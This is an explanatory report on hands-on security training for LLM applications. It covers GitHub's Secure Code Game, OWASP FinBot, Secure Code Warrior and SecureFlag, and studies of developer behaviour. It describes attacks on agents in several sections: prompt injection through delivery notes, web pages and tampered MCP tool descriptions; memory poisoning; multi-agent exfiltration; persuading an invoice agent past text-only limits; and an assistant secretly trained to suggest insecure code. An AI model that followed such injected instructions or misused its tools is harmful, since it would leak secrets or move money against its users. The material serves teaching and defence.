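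Input filters did only slightly better in the same tests. GitHub also defines input filtering as a check on text from the user, so a player who follows that definition in a real application could leave a large gap in its defences. In the shop, such a filter would check the customer's message but not the delivery note, which reaches the model in a tool result.

The strength of output validation depends on the rule. Searching each reply for the discount code catches accidental leaks but can miss replies that reveal the code in another form. A rule that limits what the application will accept is much stronger. If the refund function rejects any amount above the price paid, a customer cannot get a larger refund, however they word the request.

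Strict output rules are less effective at keeping secrets. Even an assistant that can answer only "yes" or "no" may reveal one bit of information per answer. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), so twenty answers could be enough to work it out.

The last defence uses a second model to check the first. In a talk transcribed in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*, Katsioloudes says that levels 3 and 4 use this technique. In the version he describes, the second model answers a question about the first, such as whether it is about to leak sensitive data. He considers this a good mitigation but not a complete defence, because people get past it.

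Katsioloudes also calls the technique "dual LLM", which could be confused with Willison's pattern of the same name, where the model that can call tools never reads untrusted text. In Katsioloudes's version, the second model only checks the first one's work, and an attacker may be able to mislead both. Claude Code's auto mode reduces this risk by not showing tool results to its classifier. A developer could similarly show the checking model only the reply and the rule, although an attacker may still be able to influence the reply's wording.

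All four defences can be useful as layers, but none of them makes it safe to give the model a secret. Katsioloudes said in the same talk that the most important step is to keep AI away from anything sensitive. In the shop, the customer could type the discount code into a form for ordinary software to check. The model's context would then show whether the customer is an employee but wouldn't contain the discount code, so the assistant couldn't leak it. A player who spends 90 minutes protecting secrets inside a model's context could easily miss this simpler solution.

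### Testing a Season 3 repair

The repair has to stop the prompts that the player has already found. Many published defences looked stronger than they were because they were tested in a similar way, against a larger fixed set of attacks. Testing against prepared attacks was less of a problem in the game's first season, because ordinary flaws often have a general fix. A parameterised query, for example, also stops SQL injections that the test doesn't include.

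The season's 90 minutes cover six levels, which gives players 15 minutes per level for both the attack and the repair and leaves little time for more testing. A team could learn more by having each player hand their repaired application to a colleague, who would look for new ways to get the secret. The player would then repair it again.

Failed attacks can also be misleading. Season 3 is based on HackMerlin, an earlier game by Bartosz Gałek in which players try to get a password from a wizard. HackMerlin's setup allowed its creator to adjust or switch off the model provider's safeguards, but GitHub left them on in Season 3 for realism. An attack may therefore fail because of those safeguards rather than the player's repair. Players can check this by running the same prompt against the original code. If it fails there too, its failure against the repaired version is not evidence that the repair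 works. Running the repaired application on several models would also show how much it depends on one of them.

### ProdBot's five levels

Season 4 replaces the chatbot with ProdBot, a deliberately vulnerable coding assistant that turns plain-language requests into computer commands. GitHub took inspiration from its own Copilot command-line assistant and from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can read a user's email, browse the web and run commands.

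According to GitHub's *Hack the AI agent*, the player tries at every level to get ProdBot to reveal the contents of `password.txt`. ProdBot gains new capabilities at each level. GitHub keeps the flaws secret, so the last column of this table gives a general risk of each capability, not the solution to the level.

| Level | Capability added | What a developer might wrongly trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell commands inside a sandboxed workspace | That every command will stay inside the workspace |
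| 2 | Access to a simulated web of news, finance, sports and shopping sites | That web pages contain only information |
| 3 | External tool servers for stock quotes, web browsing and cloud backup | That a tool does only what its description says |
| 4 | Skills approved by the organisation, and memory that lasts between sessions | That approved skills are always safe and saved notes came from the user |
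| 5 | Six specialised agents working together, with three tool servers and three skills | That another agent has already checked the data |

A new capability can make an agent's existing ones more dangerous. At Level 1, only the person typing can influence which shell commands ProdBot runs. Once it can browse, anyone who can put text on a page it reads may influence them too, even though the shell tool hasn't changed. A developer who adds web access should therefore review every tool the agent already has.

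GitHub argues that these risks are real and cites CVE-2026-25253, a serious flaw in OpenClaw. Attackers could use a malicious link to steal login tokens and take full control of someone's assistant. As GitHub describes it, this attack didn't involve misleading the model, so it is better evidence of how much an attacker gains by controlling such an agent than of the danger of prompt injection.

### Tools from other companies

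The servers at Level 3 use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard designed by Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Without a standard, developers would have to write separate code for each connection. With MCP, any application that supports the protocol can use a tool provider's server, which may run on the provider's computers or on the user's own. A connection starts like this:

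1. The application asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted arguments.
3. The application adds this information to the model's context window.

Tool calls then work as they do in the shop, except that the server runs the tool instead of the developer's own code.

The shop's developer wrote the refund assistant's tools and their descriptions. With MCP, someone else may write both, so an attacker who controls a server can put instructions in a tool's description as well as in its results. The description can affect the model even if the model never calls the tool. The server's owner may also change a tool after the developer has reviewed it.

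The server receives whatever arguments the model sends. A stock-quote tool may receive only a company's name, but a cloud backup tool receives whole files. Adding such a tool can therefore complete the lethal trifecta by giving an agent a way to send data out.

Katsioloudes advises people to install MCP servers only for tools they already trust. This lowers the risk of a malicious server, but a trustworthy server can still deliver an attacker's text. For example, if the shop connects its assistant to a server run by its delivery company, the server will pass on delivery notes written by other people. The developer should treat those notes as untrusted, however reliable the company is.

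### Skills, memory and other agents

ProdBot's skills are plugins that automate tasks. In many agents, a skill is mainly a text file of instructions, so it is easy to mistake for documentation. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, reports a talk in which Podjarny argued that skills are software because agents carry them out. They therefore bring the same risks as other third-party code. A skill's author may have hidden something malicious in it or made a security mistake.

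An organisation's approval reduces these risks only for the version and the use that somebody reviewed. For example, a skill that exports the day's orders to a spreadsheet may be fine for the shop's manager but not for an assistant that talks to customers.

An agent's memory can make it harder to tell where text came from. If the agent reads an instruction on a web page and saves it as one of the user's preferences, it may follow that instruction in every later session. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this kind of persistence in 2023. Developers can reduce the risk by storing each note with its source and letting users see and delete what the agent has saved.

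Level 5 combines all of this in a system that supposedly sandboxes every agent and verifies all data in advance. GitHub invites players to test both claims. In general, separate sandboxes may not be enough when agents can exchange messages. For example, one agent may be able to read private files and another to send messages outside the system. Neither can leak the files alone, but they can do it together if the first passes the contents to the second.

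A claim that data is "verified" also needs more detail, because a virus check, for example, doesn't test whether a document contains instructions to an agent. If all six agents can write to each other, there are 6 × 5 = 30 message routes, and the developer has to decide what each recipient may do with what it receives. Each message also needs a record of where its contents came from, which was missing when Peters-Gill and colleagues first connected several CaMeL agents.

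### What a completed level proves

Completing a Season 4 level shows the player found one way to get the file. GitHub hopes players will learn to recognise similar weaknesses when they review an agent's design or decide how much freedom to give it. ProdBot's gradual build-up should help, since players can see what each new feature adds.

There is some evidence that the game raises awareness. A maintainer of evcc, an open-source project, played it during a GitHub training programme. In evcc's *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026), the maintainer calls the season on LLM applications "eye-opening", whereas the earlier levels on SQL injection and XSS covered familiar material. GitHub Security Lab's *Secure Code Game*, the game's home page, has similar praise from other players but no measurements of what they learned.

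Players still have to work out how the exercise relates to a real attack. In the game, they type requests to ProdBot and read the password on their own screen, but the owner of a personal assistant could usually just open the file. The more realistic danger is that text from someone else, such as a web page, makes the assistant read the file and send its contents elsewhere. After each level, players should ask who could have supplied the harmful text and how the password would have reached that person.

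Season 4 seems to offer little practice in repair. GitHub says fixing vulnerable code while keeping it working has been the game's philosophy in every season, and in the README it promises practice in "securing" agents. But the only task GitHub describes for Season 4 is to obtain the file, and it says players do everything through plain-language requests to ProdBot. A player who does only this never restricts a permission, writes a check or tests a repaired agent.

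This omission is odd, because Katsioloudes argued in his talk that the security field has plenty of ways to find flaws and that the real problem is fixing them.

A team could add a repair exercise by running ProdBot under an operating-system account that can't read `password.txt`. The same restriction would have to apply to every agent, skill and tool server that ProdBot can use. To test it, the team would try to open the file directly from each account and check that the operating system blocks each attempt. It would also check that ProdBot can still do ordinary work, such as creating a file in its workspace.

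If the restriction covers every component, it should protect the password at all five levels, however an attacker words the request. A manipulated ProdBot could still delete the files it is allowed to change, so the team could next work out which of those files ProdBot needs to be able to delete.

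## Labs in which the developer writes the defence: OWASP FinBot, Secure Code Warrior and SecureFlag

FinBot is a free online exercise from OWASP in which learners attack a fictional company's AI agents and then set up a defence. The agents register suppliers, check them for fraud, process their invoices and send them messages. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) compares FinBot to Juice Shop, OWASP's deliberately insecure web shop. Secure Code Warrior and SecureFlag sell coding labs in which a developer changes vulnerable code and the platform checks the result.

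### Five attacks and one defence

Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026), in *OWASP FinBot Lab*, set out a three-hour workshop that they taught at a security conference in April 2026. They planned 95 minutes for five labs on attack and 25 minutes for one on defence. Four of the attacks exploit excessive agency:

- The invoice agent can approve a large invoice from a vendor with a low trust rating, because the limit on approvals is only text in the agent's instructions.
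- The vendors' chat assistant can delete other vendors' files. The website shows each vendor only their own files, but the assistant's tools don't check who owns a file.
- An assistant for the company's staff can look up bank details, send email and contact any web address. The learner tampers with the description of the email tool, and a routine request to notify vendors then leaks the details.
- The vendors' chat assistant can run scripts on the server, which no vendor needs.

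In the invoice lab, learners first submit a large invoice with a plain description. The agent will probably reject it or hold it for review. They then submit an invoice for the same amount with a more persuasive description. If the agent approves the second invoice, learners have seen that the limit depends on how the vendor words the description.

In the sixth lab, learners connect a guardrail that inspects tool calls. Oakley and Modalavalasa say in their workshop slides that learners will "build" this defence, but the lab guide supplies a finished guardrail that requires no coding. Learners paste its web address into a settings page, switch it on and trigger an invoice approval. The guide also includes the message format, so learners can write their own guardrail afterwards.

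### How a check on tool calls works

Suppose a company lets its agent approve an invoice over £5,000 only if the invoice matches a purchase order, the company's record of something it ordered. A cleaning firm submits invoice 2207 for £12,600, which has no matching purchase order, and writes in the description that the finance director has already approved it.

1. The model reads the invoice and outputs a call to `approve_invoice` with the invoice number.
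2. Before running the tool, the application sends the tool's name and arguments to the guardrail.
3. The guardrail looks up invoice 2207 in the accounts and finds the amount and the missing order.
4. It returns "block" and a reason.
5. The application doesn't run the tool, and an employee gets the invoice to review.

The guardrail's rule could be as short as this:

```
def check(tool_name, arguments):
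    if tool_name != "approve_invoice":
        return "allow"
    invoice = accounts.get(arguments["invoice_id"])
    if invoice.amount > 5000 and not invoice.purchase_order:
        return "block"
    return "allow"
```

The description can't influence this rule because the code never reads the description. The code also takes the amount from the accounts rather than from the model, which might have copied a false figure from the invoice.

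The rule's weak point is its second line, which lets every other tool through. If the agent can also call a tool that pays vendors directly, the guardrail will allow the payment. It is safer to list the tools the agent may use and block the rest.

The developer also has to decide what happens if the guardrail doesn't respond. Anthropic offers organisations a similar check that holds each tool call until the customer's server replies or a time limit runs out. If calls go through after the time limit, an attacker can bypass the guardrail by overloading it. If calls are blocked, a fault in the guardrail stops the company from approving invoices. Blocking is usually better for payments, since a late payment to a supplier costs less than a fraudulent one.

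In the workshop, FinBot's guardrail only records its verdict, and the tool runs even if the verdict is "block". Learners score points when the guardrail would have prevented the approval, but a learner who sees "block" on the screen could easily assume that the invoice went unpaid. Companies can also use this passive mode before they enforce a new rule, to find out how many legitimate invoices it would block.

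### What the check misses

Oakley and Modalavalasa argue that every attack in their first five labs ends in a tool call, so a guardrail can catch it no matter how the attacker misled the agent. This is true of the four attacks described above. But in the remaining lab, the learner gets the invoice agent to reveal its confidential approval rules in its end-of-task summary, which a guardrail that checks for approvals, emails and scripts would miss.

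A rule like the one above also checks each call separately. If the cleaning firm splits its bill into three invoices of £4,200, all three pass, although they add up to £12,600. To catch this, the guardrail would have to keep a running total for each vendor.

FinBot's message to the guardrail has no field for what the user asked or for the text that led the model to make the call. If the company is disputing one of two invoices that both match purchase orders, and an injection gets the agent to approve the disputed one, the guardrail allows it. fissible's *Verdict*, which describes a small open-source permission check for agents, acknowledges the same limit. The software "does not bound intent", so a manipulated agent can pick any record that its user is allowed to change.

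Some arguments make it hard to tell what the tool will do. An invoice number identifies one record, but a script can do almost anything, and a guardrail would have to read the script to work out its effects. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes a check that, for some tools, receives a list of the files a call is likely to affect. The documentation warns that this list may be incomplete or too broad.

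Finally, a check that runs before a tool call can't inspect what the tool returns. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a separate check afterwards, especially for tools that fetch outside content such as web pages. FinBot can also send tool results to a guardrail, but the workshop's defence lab doesn't use this feature.

### Filtering calls and removing tools

Developers can defend against each of the four attacks in at least two ways, by adding a guardrail or by taking away power that the agent doesn't need.

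| Attack | Guardrail on the tool call | Removal of excess power |
|---|---|---|
| Large invoice from a low-trust vendor | Look up the amount and the trust rating, then block | Let the agent recommend large invoices but not approve them |
| Deleting another vendor's file | Compare the file's owner with the vendor who is logged in | Give the assistant a login that opens only that vendor's files |
| Leaking bank details | Search outgoing messages for bank details | Disconnect the tool that contacts any web address, and send email only to vendors' registered addresses |
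| Running a script on the server | Search the script for dangerous commands | Disconnect the script tool |

The guardrail is the only defence that learners practise in the workshop. The guide attributes the last two attacks to excess tools and recommends least privilege, but no lab has learners disconnect a tool. Of the twelve further challenges the guide lists, only one is about defence, and it involves another guardrail.

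Guardrails do have one practical advantage, because a developer can add one before finding out how the attacker got in. Modalavalasa's *Perfectly Compliant, Completely Compromised* describes a live demonstration of this with the tampered email tool. A guardrail of about 40 lines blocked the leak and let harmless lookups through, while the tampered description stayed in place. But the demonstration replayed an attack that its author already knew. As long as the assistant can contact any web address, the company depends on the guardrail to recognise bank details in whatever form they are sent.

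Microsoft likewise tells users that its agent hooks, which can block or log tool calls, complement the settings that limit what an agent can do but don't replace them.

FinBot's source code is public, so a team could add the missing exercise to its own copy. The team would disconnect the script tool from the vendors' assistant, repeat the attack, and check that vendors can still upload a file and ask about an invoice.

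### Secure Code Warrior: an editor in the browser

Secure Code Warrior's coding labs show instructions on the left of the browser window and a code editor on the right. According to Secure Code Warrior, the developer changes the code, presses "Submit" and learns whether any issues remain; if none do, the next step opens. Hints are available, and a developer who gets stuck can ask for the solution to the step. The company says in a video about the labs that the feedback includes suggested code tailored to the developer's mistakes.

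Secure Code Warrior's "missions" are simulated applications that the learner attacks. In a company media release, a user describes seeing the application and its code on one screen, learning how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and then exploiting it. In *Cybermon Is Back*, Holt (2026) announced four missions on AI, including one on excessive agency and one on each form of prompt injection. Each comes with a guided warm-up, and learners can watch a video of the full solution afterwards.

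The activities in Secure Code Warrior's *AI may write code, but skill secures it* use MCP, LangChain (a library for building LLM applications) and Terraform (a language for describing cloud systems). The labs apply Terraform to Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. The vulnerabilities named differ by type of activity.

| Part of the catalogue | Prompt injection | Excessive agency |
|---|---|---|
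| Coding labs | Direct | Not named |
| Missions | Direct and indirect | Named |
| Bedrock topics | Direct | Named |
| MCP topics | Direct and indirect | Not named, but missing access control is |

On this evidence, developers will certainly find exercises in exploiting excessive agency but may not find any in repairing it. The Bedrock topic could be an exception, because developers set cloud permissions in Terraform files and a natural exercise would be to delete a permission that the application doesn't need.

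*Secure Coding for Software Engineers*, Danhieux's entry in an EU training catalogue, lists the training at €30,000 but doesn't give the number of learners that price covers.

### SecureFlag: a lab on an agent's permissions

SecureFlag gives each learner a complete virtual computer with ordinary development tools, which its *Secure coding and code review labs* contrasts with editors that run in the browser. SecureFlag's *Labs* divides an exercise into four stages: the learner reads the scenario, starts the vulnerable application, attacks it and then repairs it. The attack is optional, and the repair completes the lab.

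SecureFlag says its labs on agents and MCP cover direct and indirect prompt injection, badly stored credentials and misconfigured servers that expose internal tools. Its *Secure Coding With AI* describes another course with labs on attacks against coding agents, including attacks through MCP servers and through text the agent finds in its environment.

In the most relevant lab, developers fix an MCP agent "whose permissions have expanded beyond what it needs". It is the only exercise described here whose stated task is to correct an agent's excess permissions. The lab belongs to a course announced in SecureFlag's *OWASP MCP Top 10* (2026). The course is based on an OWASP list of risks for MCP applications, where this problem is called "scope creep". An agent starts with few permissions and gains more over time, as the vendors' assistant in FinBot might have done.

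SecureFlag's free lesson *Excessive Agency Vulnerability in LLM* suggests what such a repair might involve. In its example, a financial company adds a plugin that recommends investments but can also make payments. Nobody uses the payment function, but it stays enabled, and a manipulated model eventually calls it. The lesson recommends much the same fixes as OWASP, beginning with limiting the plugin to the functions the application needs.

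A buyer without an account can't check whether SecureFlag's lab requires the learner to remove permissions or would also accept a filter in front of them. The buyer also can't check how Secure Code Warrior tests a submission, or whether either company's AI coding labs run a live model. Secure Code Warrior (2024) stated that its guided walkthroughs, including one on excessive agency, used real models, but the walkthroughs are separate from the coding labs.

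### Three ways to grade a repair

**Automated tests** run the repaired program and compare the results with what should happen. A good set checks that a dangerous action fails and that ordinary work still succeeds. SecureFlag's labs generally show learners one message if the code is still vulnerable and another if they have broken something, though the AI labs may differ in detail.

A blocked attack is more direct evidence, but a useless repair can also block an attack. FinBot's defence lab counts as complete when the guardrail returns "block" for an invoice approval. The lab doesn't require any legitimate approval to get through, so a learner can pass with a rule that blocks every invoice approval.

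Learners can also tailor a defence to the tests used to grade it. In *Bring Your Own Guardrails*, a player describes a contest to write guardrails for a school chatbot. The player passed by working out which questions the grader was sending and blocking those.

Passing this way is harder when the attackers are people. *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails* (Van hamme, 2025) describes an event where participants built guardrails to protect secrets and then attacked each other's. They got past every guardrail within 40 minutes. Blue41 has a commercial interest in this result because it sells monitoring software as a further layer of protection, but the result agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found. A drawback of grading this way is that a learner's score depends on the other participants.

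**Matching against a model answer** works well for questions that have one right answer. Secure Code Warrior (2025) lists "vulnerable" and "secure" versions of its AI Challenges, in which developers judge code written by an AI assistant. The platform therefore probably compares the learner's verdict with a stored one. Matching works less well for repairs, because two correct repairs can have quite different code. For example, one developer might disconnect FinBot's script tool, while another might remove the tool's permission to run.

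SecureFlag shows its model answer only after the learner's own repair has passed, when the learner can still learn from it. Secure Code Warrior gives out the solution to a step on request, so completing a lab there doesn't prove that the developer worked out the repair.

### Grading when the output varies

As in PortSwigger's labs, an attack on a live model may fail by chance, and repeating it doesn't always expose a weak repair. Suppose a learner rewords the invoice agent's instructions, and the success rate of an attack falls from 60% to 5%. If the platform repeats the attack 20 times and requires every attempt to fail, this repair will still pass 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The learner would then believe the new wording had solved the problem.

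Repeating an attack gives stronger evidence that a defence works, but it takes 299 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. FinBot's agents need 15 to 30 seconds to process an invoice, so 299 consecutive attempts would take about 75 to 150 minutes, while the lab lasts 25 minutes. Even then, the result would apply to only one wording of the attack.

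A platform can also reject a good repair because the agent's output varies from run to run. If the repaired agent handles an ordinary invoice correctly 95% of the time, a platform that requires all five runs to be correct will reject about 23% of good repairs.

When the result is text, the platform also needs a way to judge it. In FinBot's lab on leaked approval rules, a second model scores the agent's summary from 0 to 100, and the attack succeeds at 80. A summary that mentions one or two approval limits in passing should score between 40 and 69. This threshold is reasonable for rewarding a thorough attack, but if a platform used it to grade a defence, a repaired agent could still leak one limit at a time and pass. The second model's scores may also vary, which matters most for summaries near the threshold.

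### Testing a permission

A platform can test a permission without running the model, as with the database login in PortSwigger's lab. To grade the removal of FinBot's script tool, it could request the list of tools that the MCP server offers the vendors' assistant and compare it with an approved list. It should then call the script tool by name under the assistant's login and check that the server rejects the call, because a server may hide a tool from the list and still run it. Each test takes a fraction of a second and should give the same result every time. If the server rejects the call regardless of its arguments, an injection can't get the call accepted, however it is worded.

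The invoice rule is almost as easy to test, because it is ordinary code that takes a tool name and an invoice number. The platform could try invoices of £5,000 and £5,001, with and without a purchase order, and only the larger invoice without an order should produce "block". This test stops working if the guardrail uses a model to decide, because the guardrail's verdicts may vary too.

These tests can't show that the remaining permissions are safe. An invoice agent has to be able to approve some invoices, and it may approve the wrong ones. Measuring how often that happens still requires tests with the live model, but a learner's pass or fail doesn't have to depend on them.

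A company considering one of the commercial products could use a trial account to submit deliberately bad repairs. In the lab on excess permissions, one bad repair would be to add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent not to use the extra tools. If the platform accepts this, it is not testing permissions. Another would be to disconnect all of the agent's tools, which a platform would accept only if it does not test whether the application still works.

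## Studies of whether hands-on security training changes what developers do

Even a well-graded lab is weak evidence of how developers will work a month later. Researchers have measured whether people enjoy security training, what they know afterwards, how well they do in the exercise, and how secure their later code is. Employers pay for training to get safer software, so only the last measure tests whether they got it. A developer can enjoy a course, pass a quiz and solve every lab, and still give a shop's refund assistant a login that can pay out any amount.

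### Awareness and behaviour in the Bifröst study

Park, Park and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, compared what students thought of AI-generated code with what they did when a model gave them some. They surveyed 68 undergraduates in a security class and studied the 61 who had already used AI programming tools, 51 of whom had completed security coursework.

The researchers measured awareness by asking the students how much they trusted the security of code from AI tools, and why. About half (31) distrusted it, 19 were neutral and 11 trusted it. Two of those who trusted it said this was because the code worked.

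To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the students two Python tasks and an AI assistant inside their code editor. They had secretly trained the assistant's model to suggest insecure code, as part of a classroom system called Bifröst. For the encryption task, it suggested ECB, a mode that can reveal patterns in the encrypted data. For the task on running system commands, it suggested a setting that can let an attacker add commands. Both suggestions ran without errors, and the instructions didn't mention security. The students could change or reject any suggestion before submitting.

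In the encryption task, 58 of the 61 students submitted insecure code. In the command task, 60 did.

| View of the security of AI code | Students | Submitted insecure encryption | Avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 31 | 28 | 3 |
| Neutral or trust | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Park and colleagues suggest that distrust is a useful first step, since all three students who avoided the insecure encryption had expressed distrust. Three students are too few to show this. Even if distrust made no difference, there would be about a 12% chance that all three came from the distrustful group. Two of them avoided the insecure encryption by naming a secure mode in their request, and only one received the insecure suggestion and replaced it.

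The researchers conclude that the students had the knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. That may be right, but they inferred the knowledge from coursework and didn't test whether the students could recognise ECB as a flaw. Someone can distrust AI code in general without knowing which line is wrong. This matters for training because a reminder or an automatic check might help developers who forget to look, but those who wouldn't recognise the flaw need teaching.

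*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) suggests that reminding developers about security is not enough to make their code secure. In the study, 44 professional developers did programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. None produced a fully secure implementation either way, and many didn't realise that their code was still insecure.

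Bifröst also sent each student a report explaining the flaws in their code. Among the 21 students whose answers the researchers could match before and after, the number expressing distrust rose from 10 to 15. The students had just learned that the assistant had deceived them, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The study had no comparison group and included no further coding task, so it doesn't show whether the students would catch the next insecure suggestion.

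### Enjoyment and opinions

*Raising Secure Coding Awareness for Software Developers in the Industry* (2021) justified security games partly on the grounds that players typically enjoy them and that happy developers write better code. Enjoyment probably helps people finish voluntary training. But better code isn't necessarily more secure, so this argument can't replace testing the code.

In *Enabling Secure Coding*, Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues (2025) studied a training platform with a built-in chatbot. Developers first looked for flaws in a piece of code on their own, then asked the chatbot for help, revised their comments and submitted a fix. The researchers tried the platform at a three-day workshop for industry developers, where 18 of the 19 participants used it and answered a survey.

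Twelve of the 18 agreed that generative AI increases productivity, and 12 agreed that it improves vulnerability detection. The paper's summary presents such answers as a finding that AI assistance "can boost productivity, reduce errors, and uncover more defects". The study didn't measure any of these effects. It had no group working without the chatbot, and it didn't report how many of the submitted repairs were correct.

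The chat logs are more informative than the survey. The researchers removed duplicates, submissions without a chat and those that relied mainly on other AI services, which left 28 of the 74 submissions, from 13 people. Most began with a message such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?", although the chatbot had no list of the flaws to check against. This suggests that even experienced developers may treat a model's answer as a complete review. But the sample is small, and Amburi and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers at a security workshop are likely to be unusually interested in security.

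### What learners say they know

Many exercises use code the learner has never seen. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) tested whether students learn more from flaws in their own work. Their system, InjectEd, used a language model to insert a known type of vulnerability into a student's finished project. An instructor then chose the most plausible and instructive of six altered files for each student.

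The researchers randomly assigned students on two university courses to see either their own code, altered to include a vulnerability, or a textbook example of the same vulnerability. The 71 students who took part then rated the example they had seen and their own understanding on twelve five-point scales.

Only one of the twelve ratings differed significantly. Students who saw their own code reported less confusion, averaging 1.93 compared with 2.37 for the textbook group. They rated their ability to fix the flaw slightly higher, but the textbook group rated its understanding and confidence slightly higher. The paper nevertheless states that the InjectEd group gave consistently higher ratings for learning.

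The difference in confusion could be due to chance. If the two kinds of example were equally good and the twelve ratings were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). The paper also reports the effect size as a correlation of 2.53, which must be an error because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Frazier and Damevski measured what students believed they had learned, but didn't ask them to find or repair a new flaw. Such self-ratings can mislead, since the professionals failed to recognise their own insecure code.

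### Scores in a competition

Competitions measure performance directly. In a capture-the-flag contest, players exploit deliberately flawed programs to find hidden strings called flags. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed an international contest in which teams had to use language models. In the main 2025 event, teams had ten days for 16 challenges and could direct a model themselves, build an agent that worked alone, or combine the two. Of 75 registered teams, 38 took part and 22 made valid submissions.

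| How the team worked | Teams | Average challenges solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Combination | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

These figures don't show that agents made the teams better. Teams chose their own method, and those able to build an agent probably already had more experience, as Xi and colleagues point out. Two of the groups are also tiny, and the averages leave out the 16 teams that took part but made no valid submission.

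It is also unclear how much of the performance was the learners' own. The researchers used a model to classify 48 conversations from teams that directed a model themselves. The teams' model led the problem-solving in 29 conversations, which averaged fewer than two rounds. Only seven were collaborative, and these averaged about ten rounds. The counts are approximate, since human reviewers agreed with the labels in 12 of the 15 conversations they checked.

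A learner who pastes a challenge into a chatbot and receives the flag may learn very little. The same problem affects any coding lab whose instructions a learner can copy into a chatbot. The contest's organisers required teams to submit their conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions, and rejected answers that didn't follow from those records. An instructor could use such records to grade a learner's reasoning, but they wouldn't show what the learner could do on a later project. Xi and colleagues plan to add tests before and after future contests.

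### Code written after training

*A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether training changes what developers do. Twelve developers, half of them with at least six years' experience, used the same language model to build part of a web application that handles accounts, logins and permissions. They then received security training and built a second, comparable part from a clean start. Half did the two sets of tasks in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty was unlikely to explain the result.

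The training taught participants where different defences belong in an application and how to state security requirements in a prompt. For example, a prompt that asks for a page displaying a record should also specify who may open that record.

Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 programs by hand. They found 162 weaknesses in the programs written before training and 111 in those from afterwards, a drop of 31%. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. On a score that gave more weight to severe weaknesses, nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse.

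| Kind of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, passwords and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Authorisation and access to records | 30 | 14 |
| Secrets, sensitive data and encryption | 16 | 15 |
| Availability and resistance to abuse | 13 | 15 |
| Sessions and browser security | 8 | 8 |

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the training worked. Every developer did the two tasks in the same order, and no group repeated the work without training, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The reviewers were also evaluating their own training, which could have affected their judgement. The developers used the new prompting method as part of the second task, so the study doesn't show whether they would keep using it in their normal work.

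The programs still had an average of more than nine weaknesses each after training, so Kharma and colleagues present training as an addition to secure defaults, automated analysis and expert review.

An earlier experiment did have a comparison group. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers wrote ten functions, practised securing other code with one of two analysis tools, and then wrote the same ten functions again without a tool. Those who had practised with the researchers' new tool improved more. But both groups had practised, so the experiment can't show how much better practice is than no practice. The developers may also have remembered particular functions from their first attempt.

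Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) examined developers' existing experience in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They asked 159 developers, recruited through a freelancing site, to build a small web application and pay attention to security. Among the 138 whose programs worked, those with security experience averaged 1.95 out of 5 for security and those without it averaged 2.20, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. General programming experience, however, was associated with more secure code.

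This shows that an employer shouldn't assume that somebody with a security course on their CV will write safer code. It doesn't show that training is useless, because Jost and colleagues counted a single course, a degree and a job in security all as "security experience".

### No direct test for prompt injection or excessive agency

No published study seems to have trained developers on prompt injection or excessive agency and then tested an application they built. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) does describe a university course in which students attack applications through both weaknesses. In one exercise, a poisoned document makes an agent run commands through a terminal tool. An employer would want to know whether these students later leave such a tool out of their own agents.

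The gap between awareness and behaviour probably exists in LLM development too. An agent with too many permissions works in an ordinary test, just as the insecure encryption did, so a developer who can define least privilege may still accept a coding assistant's suggestion to use an administrator's login.

In the study by Kharma and colleagues, authorisation weaknesses fell by more than half. This is some reason for optimism about excessive agency, because most repairs for it are decisions about authorisation. But developers often determine what an agent can do by choosing its tools or credentials, and the study's tasks may not have tested those choices. Weaknesses involving resistance to abuse did not decrease, which is a concern because agents also need protections against abuse, such as rate limits.

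The results are a poorer guide to training on prompt injection, because there is no reliable fix for developers to learn. A study of that training would have to test whether developers limit what a successful injection can do. A developer who had only learned to write firmer system prompts should fail that test.

Researchers could run such a study by randomly giving half of a group of developers the training and, a month later, asking everyone to build the shop's refund assistant, with no mention of security. Graders who didn't know who had been trained would call each payment function directly with an excessive refund, then attack the whole assistant with instructions planted in delivery notes. They would also check that honest customers still got their refunds.

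The study would need far more developers than the 12 whom Kharma and colleagues trained. If training cut the share of developers who would let the assistant refund too much from half to a quarter, researchers would need about 58 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Completion counts and Trust Score

Companies usually have to rely on figures from the training platform. The simplest is the number of completed labs, which shows that people took part but is weak evidence of skill if learners can look up the solutions.

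Secure Code Warrior also offers Trust Score, which rates a company's developers from 1 to 1,000, according to ITOps Times, and lets the company compare itself with others in its industry. Secure Code Warrior's *Trust Score* says the score is calculated from learning activities completed on the platform, and the benchmark draws on 250,000 learners at more than 600 companies. A sample this large makes comparisons between customers more precise, but it doesn't show that companies with higher scores produce safer software, because the score isn't based on the software they build.

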